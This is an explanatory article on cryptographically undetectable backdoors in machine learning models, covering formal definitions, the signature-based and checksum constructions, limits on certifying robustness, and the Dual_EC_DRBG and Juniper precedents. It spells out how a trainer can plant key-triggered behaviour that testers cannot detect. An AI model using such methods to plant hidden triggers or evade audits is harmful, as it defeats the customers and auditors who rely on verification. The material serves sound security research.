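# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors in machine learning models

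## What a planted backdoor is and what makes it undetectable

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a mechanism that the model's trainer plants on purpose. It lets anyone who holds a secret, the backdoor key, change the model's output on chosen inputs, while the model behaves as the customer expects on other inputs. Security researchers have built such backdoors since about 2017, mostly by trial and error. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave a precise cryptographic definition of an undetectable backdoor and proved, under standard assumptions, that such backdoors exist. By this definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honest one, meaning one that the agreed training algorithm produced without tampering.

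### The bank and its loan classifier

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses the example of a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The inputs are the customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount. The bank sets aside some labelled applications, runs the finished model on them and counts the errors. This is a good test of accuracy because accuracy is an average over the applications the bank expects to receive.

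Testing on held-out data is a very poor way to detect a backdoor. Suppose the model approves any application whose digits satisfy a secret condition, and an ordinary application satisfies that condition by accident with probability p. The probability that none of k held-out applications satisfies the condition is (1 − p)^k. With p = 2^−100 and a million held-out cases, the bank has less than one chance in 10^24 of seeing the hidden behaviour. Snoogle can still sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells a customer which few bits of the application to change, such as the least significant bits of the loan amount.

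The bank could also choose strange queries of its own, or open the model and study the weights. How much it can do depends on why it outsourced the work, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explained in 2023. A company with no machine learning staff might only ever test the model's behaviour, while one that only lacks computing power can specify the architecture and training procedure, then examine the result closely. Goldwasser and colleagues study both situations, and the second is much harder for the attacker.

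### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The formal set-up has three algorithms. Train is the honest one: it draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h, which labels each input −1 or +1. Backdoor also draws examples from D, but it returns a pair, a classifier h′ and a backdoor key bk. Activate takes an ordinary input x together with the key and returns a new input x′. For every x in a specified set of inputs, two things must hold:

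- x′ lies close to x, that is, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ for a fixed norm and a fixed bound γ;
- the label flips, that is, h′(x′) = −h′(x).

The norm determines what counts as "a small change". In the loan case, it might count the altered digits or measure the total size of the alterations. A second version of the definition applies to models that output a number between −1 and 1. The key holder also chooses a target, +1 or −1, and the output must be within a tolerance β of it. Activate can use the whole model h′, because Backdoor can always copy it into the key.

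Undetectability is a further requirement, since a backdoor can meet these conditions without being hidden. For every data distribution D, the models that Backdoor returns must be indistinguishable from the models that Train returns. Because both algorithms use random numbers, the requirement compares the distributions of the models they return. A distinguisher, meaning any algorithm that tries to tell backdoored models from honest ones, receives one model and must guess which algorithm produced it.

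If Train produces accurate classifiers, an undetectable Backdoor must do so too, because otherwise the bank could distinguish the two with its held-out test. For the same reason, inputs that trigger the backdoor must be vanishingly rare in D.

### Efficient tests, negligible advantages and hard problems

All of these algorithms take a security parameter n, which one can think of as the length of the key. An algorithm is efficient, or "polynomial time", if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps. Trying all 2^100 keys takes about 10^30 steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The definition limits only how fast running time grows, so an algorithm that takes n^50 steps also counts as efficient, and such a theorem does not by itself establish which n would protect a particular attacker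 from detection by a particular bank.

A distinguisher's advantage is the gap between the probability that it outputs "backdoor" when given a model from Backdoor and the probability that it does so when given a model from Train. Coin-flipping has advantage 0 and a perfect detector has advantage 1. Goldwasser and colleagues require every efficient distinguisher's advantage to be negligible, which means smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p once n is large enough. For example, 2^−n is negligible but 1/n^10 is not. The requirement is this strict because repeated tests can amplify a small advantage. An advantage of 1/100 barely helps a bank with one model, but an auditor who could obtain tens of thousands of models from the same provider could average out the noise and show that the provider plants backdoors. If the advantage is negligible, no polynomial number of samples is enough to do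 this.

The proofs start from an assumption because nobody knows how to prove unconditionally that a problem of the relevant kind is hard. The mildest assumption in common use is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The usual candidate is multiplication of large primes. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in reasonable time.

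A proof by reduction then shows that detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as breaking the assumption. The black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues is a short example. It relies on digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Suppose an efficient tester could tell the two models apart by querying them. The tester must have submitted an input on which they differ, and that input contains a signature the tester had no key to make. The tester has therefore forged a signature, so if no efficient algorithm can forge signatures, no efficient tester can tell the models apart by querying them.

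This kind of closeness is computational. Statistical closeness, which sounds stronger, is measured by total variation distance. For two distributions with densities ρ₀ and ρ₁, this distance is half the integral of |ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x)|. It equals the largest advantage that any test, however much computing power it uses, can achieve on a single sample. For example, suppose a loaded die shows six with probability 1/5 and each other face with probability 4/25. Its distance from a fair die is 1/30, so no test can achieve a larger advantage from one roll.

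Two distributions can be computationally close even when they are about as far apart statistically as possible. For example, a pseudorandom generator that stretches 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings. A tester with unlimited time could list all of these strings and almost always tell the generator's output from a truly random string, but if the generator is secure, an efficient tester does hardly better than guessing.

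Statistical undetectability is the better guarantee in every respect only if the distance between backdoored and honest networks is small enough. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoored networks whose total variation distance from honest ones is roughly √(m/n), where n here is the number of inputs to the first layer and m is the smaller number of its outputs. This bound holds against unlimited computing power, which the 2022 definition does not require. But the paper also gives a simple, efficient test, which adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, with an advantage of about the same size. The advantage shrinks as the layer compresses more, but it is not negligible, so the backdoor would fail the 2022 definition.

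### What the tester is allowed to see

Goldwasser and colleagues define three variants of undetectability, which differ in the distinguisher's access to the model. (The terms "black-box" and "white-box" describe the tester here. In much of the security literature they describe the attacker.)

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient distinguisher succeeds when it can only submit inputs and read outputs. The distinguisher may choose its queries freely and adapt them to earlier answers, so this guarantee covers far more than the bank's held-out test. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient distinguisher succeeds even with the complete description of the model, including the architecture and every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is stronger because a tester who holds the weights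 can run any query and also inspect everything else. The plain version of the signature-based model meets only the first definition, because queries do not expose the backdoor but a reader of the weights could find a signature checker next to the classifier.

Statistic-access undetectability is the weakest variant. The distinguisher receives only averages over D of some function of the model's output and the true label. Each average must agree for honest and backdoored models to within a tolerance ε. A bank that receives only an error rate has this kind of access. The 2022 paper includes the notion for completeness and bases no results on it.

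A backdoor can also be non-replicable, meaning that examples of backdoored inputs do not help anyone without the key make new ones. For instance, the bank's fraud department could collect doctored applications, each paired with its original, and this would not help it doctor others. The formal definition compares two attackers. Both have the model, but only one can ask Activate for backdoored versions of inputs it chooses. Each must output two nearby inputs that the model labels differently, and the attacker with access to Activate may not return a backdoored input it received. The backdoor is non-replicable if this access raises the chance of success by at most a negligible amount.

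The comparison is necessary because the model may have weak spots unrelated to the backdoor, so requiring that nobody can find any such pair could be impossible to meet. The rule against returning received inputs is needed because an attacker could otherwise simply pair an old backdoored input with a new neighbour of it and claim a new discovery.

Non-replicability and undetectability are independent. In the white-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues for random Fourier features, a kind of network with one hidden layer, the Activate algorithm adds the same vector to every input. Anyone who sees one input both before and after this change can recover the key by subtracting the original from the altered version. The backdoor is still white-box undetectable to an observer who has seen only the model.

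### Undetectable relative to what

The definition of undetectability includes Train, the honest training algorithm, because a backdoor is undetectable only relative to the distribution of models that honest training produces. Changing this reference distribution can make the same tampered model easy to detect.

A white-box undetectable backdoor is possible only if honest training is randomized. If Train used no random numbers, an efficient tester with the client's training data could repeat the training and compare the weights, which would reveal any alteration. A real bank may have outsourced training because it could not afford to run it, but the definition allows the tester any polynomial-time computation, including a repeat of the training.

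In some simple models, such as random Fourier feature networks, honest training draws the first-layer weights from a known Gaussian distribution and then leaves them unchanged, so one can prove that tampered weights look the same as honest ones. That proof does not extend to deep networks as people train them in practice, because training adjusts every layer. This might erase a pattern hidden in the initial random values, and no one has a formula for the distribution of the resulting weights.

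Researchers have dealt with this by choosing a reference that they can handle. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from an image classifier that someone has already trained. Since such a model has no canonical distribution over its weights, they make one, by adding random Gaussian noise to some of the weights. Under a condition on how confidently the original classifies, they prove that the noisy models give the same labels as the original and so are clean. They then prove that their backdoored model is hard to tell from these noisy clean ones. (They ask that the advantage tend to zero, which is weaker than negligible.)

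They argue that this loses nothing, because any sound detector must pass every clean model, including the noisy ones, and so cannot catch the backdoored ones. That seems right for a detector that has to be correct on all clean models, but less clearly right for a model repository. If ordinary training hardly ever produces weights with that kind of noise, the repository could reject all models that have it, clean or not, while turning away few honest uploaders. Whether the noise is noticeable in practice is an empirical question that the theorem does not address.

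The same issue is more acute for backdoors that rely on program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the existing construction of this type, even the models without a backdoor have to contain obfuscated circuits. A customer who ordered an ordinary network could reasonably object to receiving one of these, whether or not it had a backdoor.

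### Adversarial examples and the limits of certification

Ordinary neural networks have weaknesses that nobody planted. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model's output is wrong. In the familiar, sensitivity-based kind, a tiny change to the input changes the output a lot, as when faint noise makes a model mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Bogdanov and colleagues study the reverse, invariance-based kind, in which a large change to the input hardly changes the output.

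Most classifiers can already be fooled by small changes to their inputs, but Goldwasser and colleagues argue that a backdoor gives an attacker two further advantages. The first is that the change can be smaller. In d dimensions, a typical random input lies within about √d of the boundary between the two labels, for any non-trivial classifier. Their white-box backdoor needs a change of only about d^ε, where the attacker can make ε as small as desired. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, the backdoor needs a change of about 10, compared with about 100 for a natural adversarial example. The second is that only someone with the key can exploit the backdoor, whereas anyone may exploit natural adversarial examples.

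The argument about the key is weaker than it looks because their definition does not require outsiders to do worse than the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues report that outsiders can efficiently do better than the key holder for the random Fourier feature backdoor, so the later paper introduces backdoor strength to measure how much the key helps.

The more interesting case is when the models that Train returns have no natural adversarial examples. Suppose Train is robust in this sense, so that no change of size γ or less flips the label its models give to any input. This is an idealisation, because a classifier that uses both labels on a continuous input space has a boundary, and small changes will flip the labels of inputs next to it. Theorists therefore often allow the model to answer "don't know" there. Suppose also that an undetectable backdoor exists for Train, with the same bound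 γ.

Suppose an efficient test for robustness passes 99% of the models from Train, and passes a model that has adversarial examples within γ at most 1% of the time. Every model from Backdoor has such examples, because Activate produces them. The test would therefore distinguish honest models from backdoored ones with an advantage of at least 0.98, which contradicts undetectability, so no such test can exist. Any efficient test that nearly always passes the honest models must pass the backdoored ones almost equally often, even though the key holder can flip a backdoored model's output on every input. The argument does not depend on how Train achieves its robustness, so it also applies to robust training methods not yet invented, provided they admit an undetectable backdoor.

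A black-box undetectable backdoor rules out certifying a model by querying it, but a test that reads the weights might still work. A white-box undetectable backdoor rules out both methods.

Goldwasser and colleagues present undetectable backdoors as an obstacle to certifying robustness. The same argument implies that if an efficient and reliable certificate exists, and honest models pass it, the corresponding undetectable backdoor cannot exist. For example, a linear classifier labels x by the sign of a weighted sum w·x. A change of length γ moves the sum by at most γ‖w‖, so if |w·x| is larger than γ‖w‖, no such change can flip the label of x. Anyone with the weights can check this quickly. If honest training reliably yields models that pass the check at x, then a model with a backdoor that flips the label of x within γ can be detected because it will fail the check.

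Deeper networks allow a similar check. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For common activation functions, this constant is at most the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values. That product is usually far too large to certify anything useful unless training was constrained to keep it small, so the defender has to plan for the certificate before training starts. Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, also gives guarantees of this type, but they apply to the averaged model rather than the one the provider delivered.

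A certificate rules out only the kinds of backdoor it covers. An upper limit on stretching prevents small changes from having large effects, but it still allows large changes to have almost no effect. Bogdanov and colleagues use this to plant a backdoor in the first layer of their networks, which compresses its input, while every later layer obeys strict limits on stretching and shrinking. A bank could therefore hold a valid certificate against the familiar kind of adversarial example and still own a model with this kind of backdoor.

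### Proofs against track records

Many earlier papers call their backdoors undetectable or stealthy in a much weaker sense, meaning only that the detectors of the time did not find them. Choudhary and colleagues describe the resulting cycle. Early attacks stamped a visible patch onto images. The detector Neural Cleanse worked well against patches by searching for a suspiciously small change that would push inputs into one class. Attackers then moved to triggers that spread over the whole image, such as a slight warping, which could evade it. Later detectors looked for traces in the network's internal features instead, and at each stage attackers had no reason to think that the next detector would fail.

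The "handcrafted" backdoors of Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) are the closest of these attacks to the cryptographic work, because the attacker edits the weights directly. They claim that the edits introduce no artifacts, and their evidence is that the backdoors evaded existing defences. Goldwasser and colleagues object that this claim lacks a formal definition and a hardness assumption, though they think it plausible that some of these backdoors are also formally undetectable. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that the field reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that seemed to work but had no theory of why.

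Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result that favours defenders for one large family of ordinary backdoors, in which the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If that training works, the model has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a working copy of the rule. Kaneko distinguishes this from detection, because a defender who does not yet suspect anything has no labelled triggers to learn from. The theorem does not cover the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, where the secret enters through the weights or through the random numbers used in training.

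## The precedent in cryptography: kleptography and Dual_EC_DRBG

Cryptographers worried about secrets entering a system through its random numbers long before anyone applied the idea to machine learning. Encryption software uses random numbers constantly, and nobody can tell from a number alone whether someone chose it deliberately. The best documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a random number generator from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised it in 2006 and withdrew it in 2014.

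### Subliminal channels and kleptography

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the underlying problem in 1983. In his scenario, two prisoners may exchange messages only if the warden can read them, and they sign the messages so that the warden cannot forge any. Simmons showed that the signatures can carry a second message, and he called this a subliminal channel.

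His 1993 example used the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a US government design. To sign a message m, the signer picks a fresh random number k and publishes two numbers, R and S. R depends only on k, and S = (H(m) + aR)/k mod q, where H is a public hash function, a is the signer's secret key and q is a fixed prime. A recipient who also knows a can solve this equation for k. The signer can therefore use an encrypted message as k, and a warden who checks the signature finds nothing wrong. Anyone who learns k can also solve the equation for a.

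A manufacturer could use such a channel to make a device leak its owner's keys. But if the device and the manufacturer share a secret, an engineer who extracts it from one device can read the leaks from every device with the same secret. Adam Young and Moti Yung removed this weakness in *The Dark Side of Black-Box Cryptography* (1996) and *Kleptography* (1997), which gave the field its name. Their devices contain only the manufacturer's public key.

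Their main example is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each party picks a secret number c and sends g^c modulo a large prime, with g public. In simplified form, the backdoor works like this:

- The manufacturer picks a secret X and stores Y = g^X in the device.
- In its first exchange the device picks c₁ honestly, sends g^c₁ and remembers c₁.
- In its second exchange it uses c₂ = H(Y^c₁) as its secret number.
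- The manufacturer, who saw g^c₁ on the network, raises it to the power X. This gives Y^c₁, and hashing it gives c₂.

To anyone who sees only the messages, c₂ looks like an honest random choice. An engineer who opens the device will find Y and the odd instructions, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable but not white-box undetectable. But the engineer cannot use the backdoor against recorded traffic, because computing Y^c₁ from Y and g^c₁ is the hard problem that Diffie–Hellman relies on.

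### Two points on a curve

Dual EC is a pseudorandom generator with much the same structure, but its equivalent of Y is a constant in a published standard. The usual version works with an elliptic curve, the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a 256-bit prime. Two points can be added, and sP means the point P added to itself s times. A computer can find sP quickly even when s has 256 bits, but nobody has published a feasible way to recover s from P and sP (the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem).

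The standard fixes two points, P and Q. Write x(·) for the first coordinate of a point. From a secret state s₁, the generator computes

- the output r₁ = x(s₁Q), from which it drops the top 16 bits and releases the remaining 30 bytes;
- the next state s₂ = x(s₁P).

Now suppose that someone knows a number e with P = eQ, and sees one full output block. That person guesses the 16 missing bits, which takes at most 2^16 = 65,536 attempts, and uses the curve equation to recover the point R = s₁Q. Then

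eR = e(s₁Q) = s₁(eQ) = s₁P, so x(eR) = s₂.

This is the generator's next state, which determines all later output. About half of the guesses correspond to no point on the curve. Each of the others gives two points, (x, y) and (x, −y), which lead to the same next state, so about 2^15 candidates remain. The attacker can then identify the right one by checking a few more bytes of output. In Young and Yung's terms, Q acts as the attacker's public key, e as the private key, and each output block as a message from which only the key holder can work out the next state.

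A number e with P = eQ always exists, because the curve has a prime number of points. The security of Dual EC depends on whether anyone knows e. A designer can know it by choosing a random d, publishing Q = dP, and computing e as the inverse of d modulo the number of points. If d is uniformly random, so is Q, and the total variation distance between a trapdoored Q and an honestly random one is zero. Someone with unlimited computing power could find e, but still could not tell from Q whether the designer already knew it.

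A March 2007 revision made the backdoor more reliable. Users may mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request for random numbers. In the 2006 version this often stopped the attack, because the attacker could compute s₁P but needed s₁ itself to account for the extra input. The 2007 version updates the state once more at the end of each request, so the attacker can recover the updated state and only has to guess the extra input. The official reason for the extra update was to protect earlier outputs if someone steals the state. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) point out in *Dual EC* that a simpler reordering of the steps would have given the same protection without repairing the backdoor.

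### From standard to withdrawal

In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's output was biased. He could predict a bit with an advantage of about 0.0011 over random guessing, which is small but far from negligible. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved the attack in May. NIST published the standard, SP 800-90, in June 2006 without fixing the bias. The standard also included three other generators that were at least a hundred times faster than Dual EC.

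The backdoor became widely known in August 2007, when Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson gave a short talk at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. Their presentation, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, set out the algebra above and reported tests in which they replaced Q with a point for which they knew the secret. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They stated in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, since they could not know how Q had been chosen. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier advised against the algorithm in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm.

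RSA Security had made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a library that other companies build into their products, although most cryptographers then assumed that nobody would use it. On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report on an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. NIST advised against Dual EC within days, and RSA warned developers on 19 September, as the cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). NIST dropped the algorithm from its draft guidance in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015.

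### What the record shows about the NSA

Slides that NIST presented in December 2013 trace the constants P and Q to the algorithm's designers at the NSA. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the standard's two NIST authors, asked by email where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that July, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could instead be generated verifiably, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

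Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had also noticed the problem, and in January 2005 they filed a provisional patent application that described the backdoor and ways to avoid it. According to Kelsey, Ferguson reported the attack to the American standards committee that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. NIST then added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but recommended against doing so, and its certification rules accepted only the original ones.

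The public evidence strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the NSA weakened Dual EC deliberately. The New York Times wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. RSA denied that it had agreed to use a generator it knew to be flawed. Its chairman, Art Coviello, said in 2014 that the default had helped the company meet government certification requirements. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, wrote in January 2015 that the agency's failure to drop support after the 2007 talk was "regrettable". His statement leaves open whether the agency ever had e.

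Compatibility with existing devices is a plausible reason to keep the NSA's points as an option, but it does not explain why the agency stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to choose Q. The email about this restriction is better evidence of intent than the payment, because a vendor and a large customer could have ordinary motives for a payment. Still, nobody has published e for the standard points.

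### The cost of an attack on real connections

In April 2014, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues posted *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014). They replaced Q in several libraries for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, with a point whose secret they knew, then recorded connections and recovered the session keys. They had already posted this demonstration when Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in a May 2014 talk that he had challenged critics to make their own parameters and recover the data in real life, and that none had.

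The main difficulty is that TLS does not normally reveal a full output block. At the start of a connection the server sends 28 random bytes unencrypted, two fewer than a block, so the attacker must guess 32 missing bits instead of 16. This raises the number of candidate points from about 2^15 to about 2^31. Some libraries also send a random session identifier, which gives the attacker more data. The worst-case times below are for a cluster of 16 processors.

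| Library | Consecutive bytes the attacker can use | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 31 to 60 | 0.04 minutes |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 | 64 minutes |
| Windows SChannel, using earlier connections | 28 | 63 minutes |
| Windows SChannel, one connection only | 30 on average | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number and counter known | 32 | 0.02 minutes |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number unknown | 32 | 83 minutes |

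The electricity for one attack typically cost between $0.00001 and $1. OpenSSL was the exception, because it mixes the time, a counter and a process number into each request for random output. The attack on OpenSSL takes 83 minutes if the counter is known, and each unknown bit of the counter doubles that time. The OpenSSL results apply only to a repaired version. The certified original had a bug that shut down Dual EC as soon as it started, so probably nobody had ever used Dual EC in that version.

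If a server signs with DSA or its elliptic curve version, an attacker who knows the generator's state also knows the k used in the server's signature, and can solve Simmons's equation for the server's long-term signing key. With that key, recovered from a single recorded connection, the attacker can impersonate the server later.

The number of people exposed is harder to estimate. Checkoway and colleagues scanned the internet and found only 720 servers with the marker that BSAFE for Java leaves in its connections (the same paper elsewhere gives 386). The scan could not count servers running the C version, which is the easiest to attack, because it leaves no such marker by default. About 2.7 million servers appeared to run Windows SChannel, which does not use Dual EC by default.

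A proposed addition to TLS called Extended Random would have made attacks on Dual EC require less computation by having each side send more random bytes. The US Department of Defense requested and funded it, and an NSA employee was a co-author. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) finds no way that the extension increases security and offers two explanations: the NSA wrongly believed that it helped, or paid for it to make Dual EC easier to exploit. The extension never became a standard, though BSAFE contained code for it.

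### Juniper and the replaced constant

Someone who can change Q can take over this kind of backdoor even if e stays secret. In December 2015 the network equipment company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, found two changes. One was a crude bypass of the password check. The other replaced Juniper's Q, which let anyone who knew the matching secret decrypt private network traffic just by listening.

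Juniper had used its own Q rather than the NSA's, and had said in 2013 that ScreenOS used Dual EC only to seed a second generator, whose output would hide the state. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz et al., 2018) showed that this second generator never ran. The code that fetched a new seed set a shared counter to 32, but the loop that should have produced the final output ran only while the counter was below 32. Programs therefore received raw Dual EC output as their random numbers.

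The firewall sends random values at the start of a connection, and the same 2008 release lengthened them from 20 to 32 bytes. The attack is impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes, and the researchers knew of no cryptographic benefit from going above 20. They tested the whole attack on a real device with their own Q, and decrypted a single connection without seeing any other traffic. They do not know whether anyone held the secret for Juniper's original Q.

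Juniper told congressional investigators that it had added Dual EC "at the request of a customer", which it would not name. According to PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks*, Bloomberg later reported, citing unnamed employees and leaked documents, that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the algorithm and that APT5, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had altered it in 2012. CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* reports that Juniper maintains its use of Dual EC neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That could be true of the break-in at Juniper itself, but the eavesdropping on its customers depended on Dual EC.

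### Verifiable constants and their limits

The most direct remedy is to choose constants in a way that leaves the designer no room to hide anything. Cryptographers call such constants nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers. Designers often take them from the digits of π or hash a published seed. For Dual EC, the designer would hash the seed and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q. To cheat, the designer would need a seed whose hash matches the x-coordinate of a point dP with known d. Even with a large table of such points and a free choice of seeds, this takes about 2^128 steps, no fewer than solving the discrete logarithm problem directly.

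The method works less well against more common weaknesses. If one constant in a million is weak in a way that only the designer understands, the designer can try a million seeds and publish the one that works. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues made this point in *How to Manipulate Curve Standards* (2014). A designer can choose among many respectable mathematical constants, hash functions and ways to encode the input, so a procedure can look natural even though the designer picked it for its result. A verifiable procedure is therefore most convincing when the designer commits to it before the seed exists, and when outsiders supply the seed.

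Shumow and Ferguson also suggested that each instance of the generator create its own random Q and drop more output bits. Dropping half the bits would force the key holder to make about 2^128 guesses instead of 2^16.

Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues later studied such generators as a general class in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (2015). They define a backdoored generator as one whose output looks random to everyone except the holder of a key, and prove that such generators exist exactly when there is public-key encryption whose ciphertexts look random. Such encryption is enough to build one because the generator can output an encryption of information about its own state. They also study whether a user can disable an unknown backdoor by hashing the output. This fails in general if the designer knows the exact hash function in advance, because the designer can build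 the generator to survive it. It can work, under suitable assumptions about the hash function, if the user adds a random seed after the designer has finished.

Other researchers asked how to resist software that deviates from an honest specification. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) describes an attack on almost any randomised encryption scheme. The altered program encrypts a message repeatedly with fresh randomness until a secret one-bit function of the ciphertext equals the next bit of the user's key. This takes two attempts on average, and 128 ciphertexts leak a 128-bit key while each looks normal. The paper's defence is encryption that permits only one valid ciphertext at each step, which prevents the program from leaking the key through its choice of ciphertext.

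When randomness is unavoidable, some of it has to come from a source other than the suspect one. In *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz place a separate machine between the user's computer and the network to re-randomise outgoing messages. This machine needs no access to the user's secrets.

### What carries over to machine learning models

A model trainer can be in the same position as whoever chose Q. In a random Fourier feature network, for example, the trainer can draw the random first-layer weights from a distribution that looks right but has a hidden structure. Cryptographers' advice to take the choice away from the interested party also applies here. Some proposals for verified training would require the provider to prove where its random numbers came from.

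The suspicious numbers are much harder to replace in a model than in Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone could swap Q for a fresh random point and the generator would work as well as before. The later layers of a trained network depend on the particular random features they received, so replacing those features would mean training those layers again.

The possibility of a backdoor in Dual EC was also visible from its specification, which contained two unexplained points. A mathematician who asked how the points were related could work out the whole attack on paper, as Brown, Vanstone, Shumow and Ferguson did without evidence of misuse. Every copy of the generator had a key, so the only open question was whether anyone knew it, and a cautious engineer could avoid the risk by using one of the other three generators. A backdoored model differs from an honestly trained one in its weights, and the description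 of an ordinary deep network contains no comparable pair of constants for a customer to ask about.

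## Backdoors built from digital signatures

The most general construction of Goldwasser and colleagues can add a backdoor to any classifier without the training data or any further training. Like Dual EC, the finished model contains a constant that a customer could ask about, in this case the public key of a digital signature scheme. Anyone who opens the model can see this key, so the construction hides the backdoor only from customers who just submit inputs and read outputs.

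### What a signature scheme guarantees

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- Gen uses random numbers to produce a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk.
- Sign takes sk and a message m, and returns a signature σ.
- Verify takes vk, m and σ, and either accepts or rejects.

The backdoor needs a strongly unforgeable signature scheme. In the test for this property, an attacker receives vk and can request signatures on any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. To succeed, it must then produce a message-signature pair that Verify accepts and that it did not already receive. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker succeeds with at most negligible probability. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which is the weakest of the usual cryptographic assumptions.

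Under a weaker definition, a signature scheme is secure if outsiders cannot sign a new message, even if they can turn one valid signature into another on the same message. The elliptic curve version of DSA allows this, because if (R, S) is a valid signature, so is (R, q − S). This does little harm on a contract, but in a backdoored model it would let anyone who had seen one doctored input make another.

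### A checksum that anyone can copy

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a version that uses no cryptography. The attacker divides the d coordinates of the input x into n groups and draws a random n-bit string v, with one bit for each group. A group passes if its bit is 1 and it has an odd number of non-negative coordinates, or if its bit is 0 and it has an even number. The input passes the checksum if every group passes. The attacker then builds a network that runs this checksum alongside the original network N. The new network outputs N(x) if the checksum fails and the sign of one designated coordinate if it passes.

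For any fixed input, each group passes with probability 1/2 over the choice of v, so the whole input passes with probability 2^−n. But anyone who knows the groups and v can make an input pass by flipping the sign of one coordinate in each failing group. This takes at most n flips, plus one more if the designated coordinate has the wrong sign. No coordinate changes in magnitude, and the attacker can pick the coordinate closest to zero in each group, where a flip alters the input least.

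This simple version is already black-box undetectable. Until a query passes the checksum, a tester gets the same answers that N would give and learns nothing about v except that those queries failed. After q queries, the chance that any has passed is at most q/2^n, however much computing power the tester has. With n = 100 and a trillion queries, that chance is less than one in 10^17.

The checksum's weakness is that others can copy it. Anyone who can read the network can find the groups and v. Someone who sees only backdoored inputs can also recover them, because the signs in every such input satisfy the same n parity equations. With somewhat more than d − n varied examples, they can find these equations using linear algebra and then backdoor any input.

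### The full construction

The full construction replaces the checksum with a signature check. Suppose inputs are strings of d bits, and write each as x = (w, y, σ), where σ is the last n bits, y is the single bit before them, and w is everything else. The backdoored model h′ is

- h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts,
- h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise,

where h is the original model. The backdoor key is sk. To get the output +1 on an input, its holder sets y = 0, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into the last n positions. For −1, the holder sets y = 1 instead. Either way at most n + 1 bits change, so the Euclidean distance from the original is at most √(n + 1).

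The signature has to cover the output bit y as well as w. Otherwise, as van Harskamp (2025) points out in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, anyone with one backdoored input could change y to make another. Because the signature also covers w, Verify will reject it on a different input.

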